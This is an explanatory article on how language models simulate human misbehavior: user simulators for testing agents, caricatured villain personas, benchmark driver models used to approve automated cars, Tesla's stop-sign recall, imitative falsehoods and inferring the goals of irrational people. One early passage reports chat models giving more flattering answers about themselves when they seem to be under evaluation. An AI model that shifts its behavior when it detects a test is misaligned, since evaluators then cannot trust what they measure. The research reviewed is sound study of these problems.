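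Prompts that describe only a goal leave out the reasons people misbehave. A simulated customer who has to return an air purifier has no reason to be impatient unless the prompt gives one. In *General Social Agents* (2025), models without stated motives strongly favored the same option in nearly every version of a money-dividing game, while real players were split in all but one version. Adding a motive doesn't fully solve the problem, because models told to be selfish in the trust game became more selfish than people.

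*A preference for the likeliest answer* could also remove any misbehavior that most people avoid. This explanation makes a different prediction from the reward formula when most people break a rule, as when 60 percent of drivers speed on some road:

| Real share who misbehave | After the reward training in the example | Always choosing the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 100% |

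A researcher could therefore separate the two causes by testing misbehavior that most people commit. Binz and colleagues have some evidence against the likeliest-answer explanation. If post-training only made models more certain of the answer they already favored, the models would pick the human answer as often as before. The post-trained models picked it less often, so greater certainty can't be the only cause.

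*Selective records* could make even a perfect imitation portray people as too well behaved, because the survey answers it copies already flatter the people who gave them. Models also give more flattering answers about themselves when they seem to be being judged, even if nobody tells them so. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality test from five of its questions more than 90 percent of the time. The bias toward flattering answers was stronger in larger and newer models.

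Question format is one reason chat models portray people as better behaved than they are. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine chat models personas with known personalities. On ordinary rating scales, the models could easily make their personas look better than they were. The effect was much smaller when the models had to choose between two similarly flattering statements.

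These causes can operate together, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Selective or filtered text | Add observations of what people do, not just what they write |
| Post-training | Start from a base model, or reward accurate imitation |
| Missing context | Describe the person's history and situation |
| Missing stakes | Say what the person could gain or lose, and check against choices made for real money |
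| Goals without motives | Specify the motives and how common each one is |
| Preference for the likeliest answer | Sample from the model's full range of answers, or ask it for percentages |
| Flattering survey answers | Offer equally flattering options |

### Do newer models still do it?

Newer open models still show the bias, and by one measure it is growing. Binz and colleagues found that the loss from instruction tuning rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so they increasingly captured the human behavior that post-training then obscured.

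In October 2026, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reported that real players cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when their partner changed every round. Most of the small open models did not reproduce this difference. They either cooperated at a high rate in both cases or cooperated more with changing partners.

The strongest commercial models are harder to test because their developers don't release the base versions for comparison. These models don't always portray people as too polite. In Huang's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna pushed back more than the real users they simulated, and GPT-6 Luna reacted more to the assistant's mistakes. Training that rewards correct answers could have this effect.

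## How can simulated misbehavior be made accurate instead of exaggerated?

Telling an overly polite simulated customer to be furious may produce exaggerated anger rather than realistic anger. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared τ-bench tasks with and without instructions about the customer's mood. When told that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was upset. With mood instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote messages more than twice as long and used frustrated words eight times as often, but GPT-4o's messages hardly changed.

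An agent's score can therefore depend on how theatrical the simulator is. Without the mood instructions, the agent's average success rate rose from 61.4 to 68.4 percent in retail tasks but barely changed in airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues call the extra difficulty artificial. Some of it surely is, but the experiment included no angry people, so it doesn't show how much difficulty real anger would have caused.

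### Villains who are all alike

Exaggeration also makes different kinds of bad people hard to tell apart. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, an article by a psychologist who helped develop one of the scales used, describes a 2026 study by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues. They gave moral dilemmas to 404 people in China and collected 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which played characters with various good and bad traits. People with darker personalities paid less attention to moral rules. The models reproduced this tendency, but their dark characters ignored moral rules almost completely. The simulated Machiavellians, narcissists, psychopaths and sadists gave practically the same answers, even though the researchers had explained the differences to the models.

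*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of 318 people, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism each had its own pattern of moral reasoning and deception. A shop that tests its refund agent on simulated schemers, braggarts and bullies may miss these differences if the model plays all three the same way.

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed two tests for caricature. As *Shachi* (2025) explains them, *individuation* is whether a persona's answers differ from those of a default persona, and *exaggeration* is how far the simulation amplifies the features that link the persona to the topic. A good simulation shows individuation without exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulations were most caricatured for personas from political and marginalized groups, and on general, uncontroversial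 topics.

*When AI "possesses" personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 successfully simulated different levels of good and evil personality. This is compatible with the failures found in other studies, because a model can put mild, moderate and severe villains in the right order while making all of them too extreme.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, give some idea of how much too extreme. They had 17 open models divide €40 with another player, either equally or 32 to 8, and described each simulated player's selfishness on a five-step scale. Fair offers fell from 91 percent at the lowest step to 17 percent at the highest. In people, each extra point on a selfishness questionnaire multiplied the odds of a fair offer by 0.51. Four such steps down from 91 percent would leave 41 percent, so the most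 selfish simulated players were much greedier than the human pattern implies. (This assumes that one step in the prompt corresponds to one point on the questionnaire.)

The wording of the prompt also affects the size of the change. In Popa, Cola and colleagues' *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), explicit instructions to look bad raised seven models' scores for dark traits much more than a situation that gave them a reason to look bad. The study compared both with the models' ordinary answers, so it doesn't show which was closer to how people behave. But it suggests that a builder can't write "be manipulative" and expect a human amount of manipulation.

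### What accuracy requires

A simulator can be wrong about misbehavior in at least six ways. For an angry customer, a builder should check:

- *Rate*: how often customers get angry overall.
- *Trigger*: what makes them angry.
- *Form*: whether they swear, threaten to cancel, or type "No" three times.
- *Severity*: how bad the insult or threat is.
- *Persistence*: whether they calm down once the agent fixes the problem.
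- *Distribution across people*: whether many customers lose their temper once or a few do it constantly.

Matching the rate alone can produce a useless test. In this invented example, a simulator makes customers angry in a random 5 percent of their turns:

| | Turns | Angry turns, real customers | Angry turns, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an agent error | 100 | 32 (32%) | 5 (5%) |
| All other turns | 900 | 18 (2%) | 45 (5%) |
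| Total | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

If the developer improved the agent so that it made half as many errors, real customers would be angry in 35 turns (16 that follow an error and 19 that don't) instead of 50. The simulated customers would still be angry in 50, so the developer would conclude that the improvement hadn't made customers angry less often.

The same 50 turns could also come from 50 customers who each snap once or from 10 who each stay angry for five turns. An agent that can handle a single outburst but not a long quarrel would do well with the first group and badly with the second.

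Ferraz and colleagues found a case in which simulated players matched people's overall acceptance rate but not how it varied with selfishness. When the simulated players received the unequal offer instead of making it, they accepted 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent for people. But people's decisions depended strongly on how selfish they were (the odds of accepting changed by a factor of 0.40 per point), while the models' acceptance rate hardly changed. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the human effect, but not about its strength. The personality prompts did change how the models justified their choices, so a researcher who read only the justifications might have thought the simulation was working.

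### Scripting difficult behavior

One way to control the trigger is to program it. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* starts with a cooperative simulated user and splits the user's goal into pieces of information, such as the destination and the number of passengers. A tracker makes sure that the agent eventually receives every piece. The researchers then add one of four behaviors:

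- *Unavailable requests*: the user asks for something the agent's tools can't do, such as booking a window seat.
- *Digression*: the user chats about something unrelated, and complains if the agent ignores it.
- *Impatience*: the user may urge, threaten or abuse the agent when it reports a failure, or when it hasn't finished although it has all the information.
- *Incomplete messages*: the user writes something like "Book train, 2" or sends a message that breaks off halfway.

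The researchers tested five agents on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings. Averaged over all ten combinations, the agents' success rates fell by these proportions compared with cooperative users:

| Behavior | Average relative fall in success |
|---|---|
| Digression | 29% |
| Incomplete messages | 18% |
| Unavailable requests | 12% |
| Impatience | 11% |

Friendly chatter did the most damage and the rudest behavior did the least, so a developer who thinks of difficult customers mainly as angry ones could miss the bigger problem. Anger did make the agents apologize much more often. Conversations were limited to 30 steps, and the apologies used up steps that the agents needed for the booking.

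The tracker ensures that the agent gets all the information, so the agent's failures are harder to blame on the simulator leaving something out. The method also produced more convincing users than describing the behavior in a prompt. Nine annotators preferred the scripted version about 70 percent of the time, though this shows only that it was the better of the two simulations.

The weak point is how often simulated users get angry and how long they stay that way. In an earlier version of *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, the chance of an outburst is 50 percent at the first failure and rises by 10 points with each further one. After three failures, only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 percent of simulated users would still be calm. Once angry, they remain cynical for the rest of the conversation, even if the agent apologizes and fixes everything. These settings are reasonable for a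 stress test, but a developer who wants to estimate how many real customers will be unhappy has to replace them with measured values.

### Copying the habits of real people

*RealUserSim* takes its simulated users' habits from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each of 7,275 people, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands for imitating how the person writes, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, along with examples from the person's own messages. The examples are meant to prevent exaggeration. Zhu and colleagues found that the simulator could overdo a habit when given only commands. A command to make typos, for example, doesn't specify how many.

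GPT-4o compared the simulated conversations with the real ones on five points, including style, patience and how people share information. The match rate rose from 24.2 percent without profiles to 45.3 percent with them. Technical knowledge already matched 93 percent of the time without profiles. On the other four points, the average rose from 7 to 33 percent, which still leaves two thirds of the comparisons without a match.

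The profiles lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points in airline tasks and 3.5 in retail. Changes for individual simulators ranged from −15.5 to +7.3 points, and both averages are only a little more than one standard error from zero. Giving the same simulator different random sets of profiles moved the results by more than these averages, with an average range of 8.0 points in airline tasks and 5.9 in retail over three runs. So the experiment is only weak evidence that realistic habits make the agent's job harder.

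Some failures also came from how the simulator played the customer. In one task, the customer was supposed to demand a refund five times and then give up without canceling. A simulated user with a hesitant person's profile agreed to cancel at the first opportunity, so the profile overrode the task. In another task, a terse user asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent canceled four instead of two. That failure, unlike the first, could easily happen with a real customer.

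Profiles are best at reproducing the form of people's behavior and how it varies from person to person. They tell us much less about what provokes people, since two thirds of the users contributed only one conversation, which may not have contained anything to get angry about. They also can't provide many examples of abuse, because the researchers started from WildChat's non-toxic conversations.

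### Making cooperation depend on the agent

Real people may confide in someone who listens but withdraw when lectured. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, built this reaction into simulated users of companion chatbots, which people talk to for company and emotional support. Each simulated user has things to reveal, from surface facts to deep vulnerabilities, behind five gates. The first gate is always open. The other four respectively require a relevant question, feeling heard, feeling safe, and deep trust.

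A language model sorts each chatbot reply into one of eight classes, and a fixed rule updates the gates. Accurately reflecting the user's feelings can open the third gate, and continuing to do so can open the fourth. Hasty advice delays progress. Judging or lecturing closes one gate and makes the user guarded about the topic, so an apology may not immediately get the user to share the information again.

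The simulation's exact rules need to be checked against how real people behave. For example, when a simulated user is at the highest level of trust, a bland reply sends them back to the second gate, while a lecture sends them back only to the fourth. It isn't obvious that people react worse to a bland reply than to a lecture, although in the simulation only the lecture makes the user guarded.

Liu and colleagues couldn't teach their simulator these reactions from real conversations alone. They had about 31,000 rated conversations with a commercial chatbot, but it had behaved well in only 2.28 percent of them, and 2.18 percent of users had both a good and a bad conversation. The data therefore contained little about how the same person responds to different treatment. So they generated synthetic conversations in which one persona met chatbots that were good, bad, or changed partway through,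 and trained the simulator on a mixture of synthetic and real conversations. Without the synthetic ones, the gating almost disappeared. The simulated users thus write somewhat like real people, but their reactions mostly follow the designers' theory of trust.

Removing the information about each persona's gates from the training data changed the ranking of 12 chatbots more than repeating the test with a new random seed did, but caused no detectable change in their individual scores. Using a prompted GPT-5.1 as the user raised every score and left the ranking almost unchanged. Evaluators therefore need to check both the ranking and the scores.

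The released simulator had a 0.993 correlation with a published leaderboard, but that leaderboard also came from simulated users with the same gating mechanism. The correlation shows that the test is repeatable, not that people would rank the chatbots in the same order.

### Learning from real users' messages

Fine-tuning lets a model learn together what triggers misbehavior, how people word it and how long they persist, without anyone writing rules. To build UserLM-8B, Naous and colleagues took 343,951 WildChat conversations and trained the model to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. A conversation with five user messages gave six training examples, the last of which taught the model when to end the conversation.

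The model also had to be given a goal, because without one it would have talked about arbitrary topics and nobody could have used it to test a particular task. GPT-4o summarized what each user had wanted but left out the details, since the model would mostly have repeated a complete description. The researchers started from a base model. They put all of a person's conversations in either the training set or the test set, so the model couldn't score well just by recognizing that person's habits.

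UserLM-8B came close to people on several measures. Its opening messages had about as varied a vocabulary as theirs (94.6 percent unique words, compared with 94.0 percent for people), while GPT-4o's were more repetitive (74.4 percent). UserLM-8B was also much better than prompted chat models at ending a conversation when the real user had. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and premature endings, was 64 out of 100, while theirs ranged from 1 to 15.

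An assistant solved 74.6 percent of math and coding problems when GPT-4o simulated the user, but 57.4 percent when UserLM-8B did. Part of this drop may be realistic, since UserLM-8B spread its information less evenly over the conversation. But UserLM-8B also conveyed less of the required information, about 76 percent compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o, and invented extra demands far more often. The test included no human users, so it is unclear how much of the drop is realistic.

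A fine-tuned simulator learns only from the situations in its data. Someone asking ChatGPT for help with an essay has less reason to be angry than an airline customer whose flight has disappeared from the system, so a simulator trained on essay requests may be too calm when playing the airline customer. The builder also has no setting to make the simulator slightly less patient.

### Choosing among the methods

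| Method | What it needs | What the builder controls | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted behavior | A list of behaviors and triggers | When each behavior occurs | Invented rates and permanent anger |
| Profiles of real people | Preferably several conversations per person | Which people to simulate | Habits that override the task |
| Gated disclosure | A theory of what earns trust, plus synthetic conversations | What the agent must do to learn more | Reactions that fit the theory but not people |
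| Fine-tuning | Many conversations in a similar setting | Mainly the user's goal | Drifting from the task and copying gaps in the data |

A small company with no conversation logs can start with scripts and treat the result as a stress test. A company with plenty of logs could have a fine-tuned model write the messages and a separate rule, fitted to the logs, decide when the customer gets angry. NeuralNDE does something similar for traffic: one network drives the vehicles, and a separate calibration sets how often the simulation allows each type of crash.

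### Checking the result against people

The best check is to put real and simulated people in the same situations, including some where the agent deliberately makes mistakes. The evaluator can then compare all six features, not just the overall rate. As with NeuralNDE, features the builder has calibrated don't count as independent evidence.

Even two groups of real people won't match perfectly. In the invented example, suppose two groups of customers each have 100 turns after an agent error, and the true rate of anger is 32 percent. The groups' rates would differ by about 5 points on average by chance. A simulator that comes within 5 points of one group is doing about as well as another group of people would, and asking for a closer match makes no sense without more data. The human score on the User-Sim Index in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* is a similar ceiling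 for simulators.

The ceiling is less useful for rare misbehavior. If one customer in 1,000 makes a threat, there is a 37 percent chance that two groups of 500 will contain no threats. Their threat rates would then match perfectly, and a simulator that cannot make threats would match them too. For behavior this rare, the evaluator needs far more conversations or a sample chosen to include the people who do it.

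Asking judges to spot the simulated user also has a limit. For Liu and colleagues, such a test can disprove a claim that a simulation is indistinguishable from a person, but can't prove it. A judge who reads one convincing angry message can't tell whether the simulator produces such messages ten times too often.

### What the records leave out

Company records undercount misconduct because people often hide it. A false refund claim that succeeds looks like an honest one in the database. A simulator trained on the fraud that the company caught would therefore produce too little fraud, and its fraudsters would be too clumsy. An agent could stop every simulated fraudster and still lose money to competent real ones. Random audits would help because they can find fraud that didn't look suspicious.

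People's reports of their own misconduct may not match their behavior. *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which people with darker personalities said they were more uncivil online. When researchers examined 57,000 of the participants' Reddit comments, they found no measurable link between personality and toxicity. Perhaps these people exaggerated, or were rude on other sites or in comments that moderators had removed. A simulation builder who made dark personas toxic because of the questionnaire could be adding a pattern that doesn't exist.

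### Who gets to be the angry customer?

Builders often give simulated people an age, an education level or an ethnicity to make them more varied. If the model associates one of these groups with bad behavior, the simulation will contain that stereotype even if the builders didn't intend it. A fraud detector trained on such simulated customers might then wrongly flag real people who write like members of that group.

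Demographic labels can be wrong. When people in WildChat hadn't stated their age or education, *RealUserSim* tried to infer it from their conversations. In a test on people whose details were known, its guesses were right only 56 percent of the time about age and 58 percent about education. A rate of misbehavior calculated for one age or education group would therefore be based partly on people from other groups.

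In four of six simulators, simulated users with more education did better in retail tasks, by as much as 15.8 points. Zhu and colleagues suspect that formal writing caused this, rather than education. In airline tasks, the highly educated users did slightly worse on average, which is also evidence against a general effect of education. If formality is the cause, someone building a simulator can vary it directly and leave education out.

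But people who get worse service have more reason to be angry, so removing every group difference could hide an agent that serves some people badly. Seshadri and colleagues found an agent that succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

If simulated anger is triggered by the agent's errors, one group can get angry more often without being given a worse temper. In the invented example, customers are angry in 32 percent of turns after an error and 2 percent of other turns. If the agent makes errors in 10 percent of turns with one group and 20 percent with another, the first group will be angry in 5 percent of turns and the second in 8 percent, although both react the same way. A builder who recorded those percentages as group traits would blame customers for the agent's mistakes, and the simulated gap would remain after the developer fixed the agent, even though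 it would disappear among real customers.

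## When should a model show how people ought to behave?

Simulated customers need realistic tempers because they stand in for the customers an agent will meet. Models of human behavior can also set the standard that a machine has to reach, control the machine, or help it work out what a person wants. There is a strong case for removing misbehavior from models that set the standard or control the machine. A model that helps a machine work out what a person wants needs an accurate account of people's faults and a separate account of their wishes.

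### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157, an international rule in force since January 2021, covers cars that take over the driving in a highway lane. These cars must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation sets some specific limits, such as a minimum distance of 26.7 meters from the vehicle ahead at 60 km/h, according to Lexploria's copy of the text. Where there is no specific rule, the car must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

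The regulation describes this driver with two computer models. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, explain how each one responds when another car cuts in. The first follows fixed steps:

1. It ignores the other car until that car strays more than 0.375 meters from the center of its own lane.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
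3. It brakes only if it would otherwise reach the other car in less than 2 seconds.
4. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop, after a further 0.6 seconds.

The second model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² while a risk is developing and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

Evaluators simulate another vehicle cutting in front of a car controlled by a model of a competent human driver. If the simulated car avoids a crash, they conclude that a competent human could have prevented it, so an automated car should too. Otherwise, they excuse the automated car for crashing in that situation.

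Including misbehavior in the benchmark would make the test easier for an automated car to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attentive drivers crash in 2 percent of dangerous cut-ins, distracted drivers crash in 30 percent, and one driver in ten is distracted. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 percent. An automated car that crashes in 4 percent of cut-ins does better than the average driver but crashes twice as often as an attentive one.

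Average human driving is still the right standard for deciding whether automated cars would reduce crashes overall, since they would replace bad drivers as well as good ones. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes one such requirement, a "positive risk balance" compared with human driving. But a person in the path of an automated car may reasonably expect it to do what an attentive driver would do.

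### An ideal driver who brakes too late

An idealized driver makes a strict test only if the numbers behind it are right. Olleja and colleagues checked the two models against 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. In each one, a real driver had braked in time to avoid a car that cut in. The researchers removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead:

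| | Fixed-step model | Proportional model |
|---|---|---|
| Median start of braking, compared with the real driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The real drivers prevented all 24, but the fixed-step model failed to prevent three of them.

The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because the researchers chose events in which people avoided a crash and excluded those involving distraction. But only 3 of the original 685 cut-ins were crashes, so excluding them probably made little difference. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were about average or slightly worse. A model of a careful driver should have braked sooner than these drivers did.

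The fixed delay explains much of the problem. If a car 1.8 meters wide starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 meters wide and drifts sideways at 0.5 meters per second, it is about 10 centimeters over the line when the model can first brake. At 1.5 meters per second, it is 1.25 meters over. All three crashes involved fast sideways movement.

The proportional model has the opposite fault, sometimes braking more than two seconds before the real driver did, and once for a car still two lanes away. If it slows down whenever a neighboring car wobbles, it may avoid a crash that no human would have foreseen, and an automated car that didn't avoid the same crash would fail the test. Regulators may want a test that strict, but they shouldn't describe its standard as the performance of a human driver.

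Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON, which is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company bases NIEON's response times on those of real drivers who were looking at the road. The model has the form

$$\text{response time}=a+b\times\text{ramp-up time}$$

where the ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. NIEON therefore reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift, which the fixed-step model can't do. Waymo makes the test stricter or more lenient through its choice of $a$, then compares its own software with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injuries.

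NIEON shows that a model of an ideal driver can be based on real people. It uses human reaction times but leaves out the effects of drink, fatigue and phones. But good driving involves more than braking quickly. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and don't measure good driving as a whole. A car that breaks traffic laws every day could still pass such tests.

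### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla began letting its Full Self-Driving software roll through some junctions where every road has a stop sign, as many human drivers do. The car could continue at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), it could do this only if the function was switched on in the settings, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

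In January 2022, Tesla discussed the function twice with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, then agreed to disable it in 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA replied that the law also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe" (Reuters, quoted in TheBlaze).

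One reasonable argument for imitating a violation as common as rolling through stop signs is that other drivers base their expectations on what people usually do. If almost everyone rolls through an empty junction, a driver following closely may not expect the car in front to stop completely. The surrounding cars in a simulator should certainly roll through stop signs as often as real ones do, or the test will miss the risk of a rear-end collision.

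The argument is weaker for the car that carries the passenger. Several of Tesla's conditions depended on the car detecting its surroundings correctly. A full stop protects people mainly when that detection fails, because it gives the car more time to notice a cyclist and the cyclist more time to get out of the way. A pedestrian may also step out expecting the car to stop, as the law requires. And the car can be predictable without breaking the law, for example by slowing down early and gently so the driver behind has time to react.

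Engineers deliberately programmed the behavior that led to the 2022 recall, but a model can also learn it by imitating people. In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the software, which learned from videos of human driving. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that the car slowed at one stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Musk said that regulators had insisted on full stops, so Tesla had specially trained the system to make them.

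The head of Tesla's software team said during the drive that only 0.5 percent of people stop completely, but it is unclear what he was counting. Kothari presents the figure as the share of people who stop at stop signs, while Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* presents it as the share of drivers who stop fully at *all* of them. The second version could be true even if drivers usually stop fully, because a driver who does so nine times out of ten has only a 0.5 percent chance of stopping fully at 50 signs in a row (0.9⁵⁰).

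Tesla Oracle (2023) reports that Musk also said the software needed videos from good drivers. Selecting good examples makes sense for a controller, but it is hard. If only 0.5 percent of recorded stops were complete, a million recordings would yield 5,000 usable ones. Many of those drivers may have stopped because another car was crossing, so the network could learn to stop for cars instead of signs. The company would need many recordings of full stops at empty junctions, or a separate rule that makes the car stop whatever the network has learned.

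Regulators have since examined other violations. Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023 because the software might cause crashes (Fortune, 2023). In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company about red-light violations, driving on the wrong side of the road and going straight from turn-only lanes. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints and 14 reports filed under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. Few people deliberately drive into oncoming traffic, so at least some of these violations probably don't come from imitation.

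Two events from 2026 more closely resemble common human violations. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. A month earlier, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported a fatal crash in New Jersey in which the car's driver assistance was on. The petition is only an allegation, and neither report establishes that the cars were copying human habits. A car can also run a stop sign because it failed to detect it.

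### Repeating what people get wrong

Common mistakes cause a similar problem in chatbots. Suppose 60 percent of the people who write about cracking their knuckles say that it causes arthritis, which it doesn't. A language model that predicts human text perfectly will repeat the mistake 60 percent of the time. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called such errors *imitative falsehoods*. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people.

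Those figures overstate how often the models were wrong in general, because the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. Larger models were generally less truthful on the remaining questions, although they did better on ordinary trivia. That is what one would expect if larger models were better at imitating people, including their mistakes.

Post-training has since reduced the problem. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions but improved greatly after RLHF. But the same kind of training often makes chat models worse at imitating people. A synthetic persona who believes the story about knuckles should repeat it, while an assistant answering a medical question should not. A developer who uses one model for both jobs needs to make clear which job it is doing.

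### A procrastinator who seems to want delay

To help people, an assistant also has to know what they want. One way to find out is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a person's goals from their actions. The program needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. Many programs assume that people choose rationally, apart from random mistakes.

Procrastination shows what can go wrong. Suppose that Tom has to fill in a tax form, which will take 10 units of effort on Monday or 12 on Tuesday. Like many people, he gives too much weight to effort that he has to make right now. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, represent this tendency with *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a cost or benefit $d$ days away by

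$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

With $k=1$, Tom changes his mind as Monday arrives:

| When Tom considers the form | Cost of doing it on Monday | Cost of doing it on Tuesday | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before Monday | 10/31 = 0.32 | 12/32 = 0.38 | Monday |
| On Monday | 10 | 12/2 = 6 | Tuesday |

A program that assumes Tom is rational will infer from his waiting until Tuesday that he preferred to wait, even though it took more effort. It might then postpone his other chores to help him. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't solve the problem. If Tom delays nine times out of ten, the program will treat the tenth occasion as the mistake, and more observations will strengthen that inference. A program that models hyperbolic discounting can infer that Tom would like to finish early, and could offer to block out Monday morning in advance.

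Evans and colleagues worked through a similar case about temptation. Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes and expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In another example, someone chooses doughnuts on two trips out of three. Counting the choices suggests that this person prefers doughnuts, but a program that allowed for temptation estimated a 59 percent probability that they prefer the cafe.

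When the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. With so few participants, that is indistinguishable from an even split, but it still means about half of them looked beyond the number of doughnuts. Accurately predicting what people do is not enough to establish what they value. The researchers point out that a model can predict a daily smoker's behavior very well and still fail to recognize that he wants to quit.

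### Can behavior alone reveal what people want?

The program could recognize Tom's procrastination because its designers had built hyperbolic discounting into it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a program can't work out both a person's goals and their faults from behavior alone, even when given exactly what the person would do in every situation.

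They describe a person with two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$ turns those wants into behavior $\pi$, so that

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The observer sees only $\pi$. For any $R$ at all, some planner produces the same behavior. At least four explanations fit everything Tom does:

| What Tom wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To finish the form early | He gives too much weight to today's effort |
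| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To avoid everything he does | He always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | He would do the same whatever he wanted |

The last three sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler theories, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The absurd explanations need little more than a description of Tom's behavior, while the sensible one also has to specify how strong each of his biases is and when it applies. Reversing both his goals and his planner gives another explanation that is about as simple as the sensible one but in which he wants the opposite.

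The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a goal are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue but don't prove that the sensible explanation is more complicated. The basic problem remains without that claim, because simplicity doesn't distinguish a set of goals from its opposite.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that two theories are equally useful for prediction if they always make the same predictions. But an assistant meant to help Tom has to choose between them, because one would lead it to remind him about the form and the other would lead it to hide the form.

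People usually understand one another's wishes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. Later researchers have therefore looked for normative assumptions that are weak enough to be true but strong enough to be useful.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the student misjudged how long the work would take. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Allowing for human bias therefore isn't enough if the program assumes the wrong bias.

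Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They made the problem solvable by assuming either that the program was given the person's goals in some tasks, or that the person was close to rational. In simulations, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But they represented the planner with a neural network, and its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

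Later results are more encouraging. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob (2024) inferred both people's goals and the limits on how far ahead they could think. On routes, conversation and chess, this method did at least as well as the usual assumption that people choose rationally but make random mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that in some settings a program can infer the goals of someone who is still learning how to achieve them, and that in others no method can guarantee this.

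### Mistakes as evidence

Human error can make people's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and measured how well a program could infer their goals. With the right model of a person's bias, the program could do better than it would with a perfectly rational person. But if it wrongly assumed the person was rational apart from random mistakes, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior altogether.

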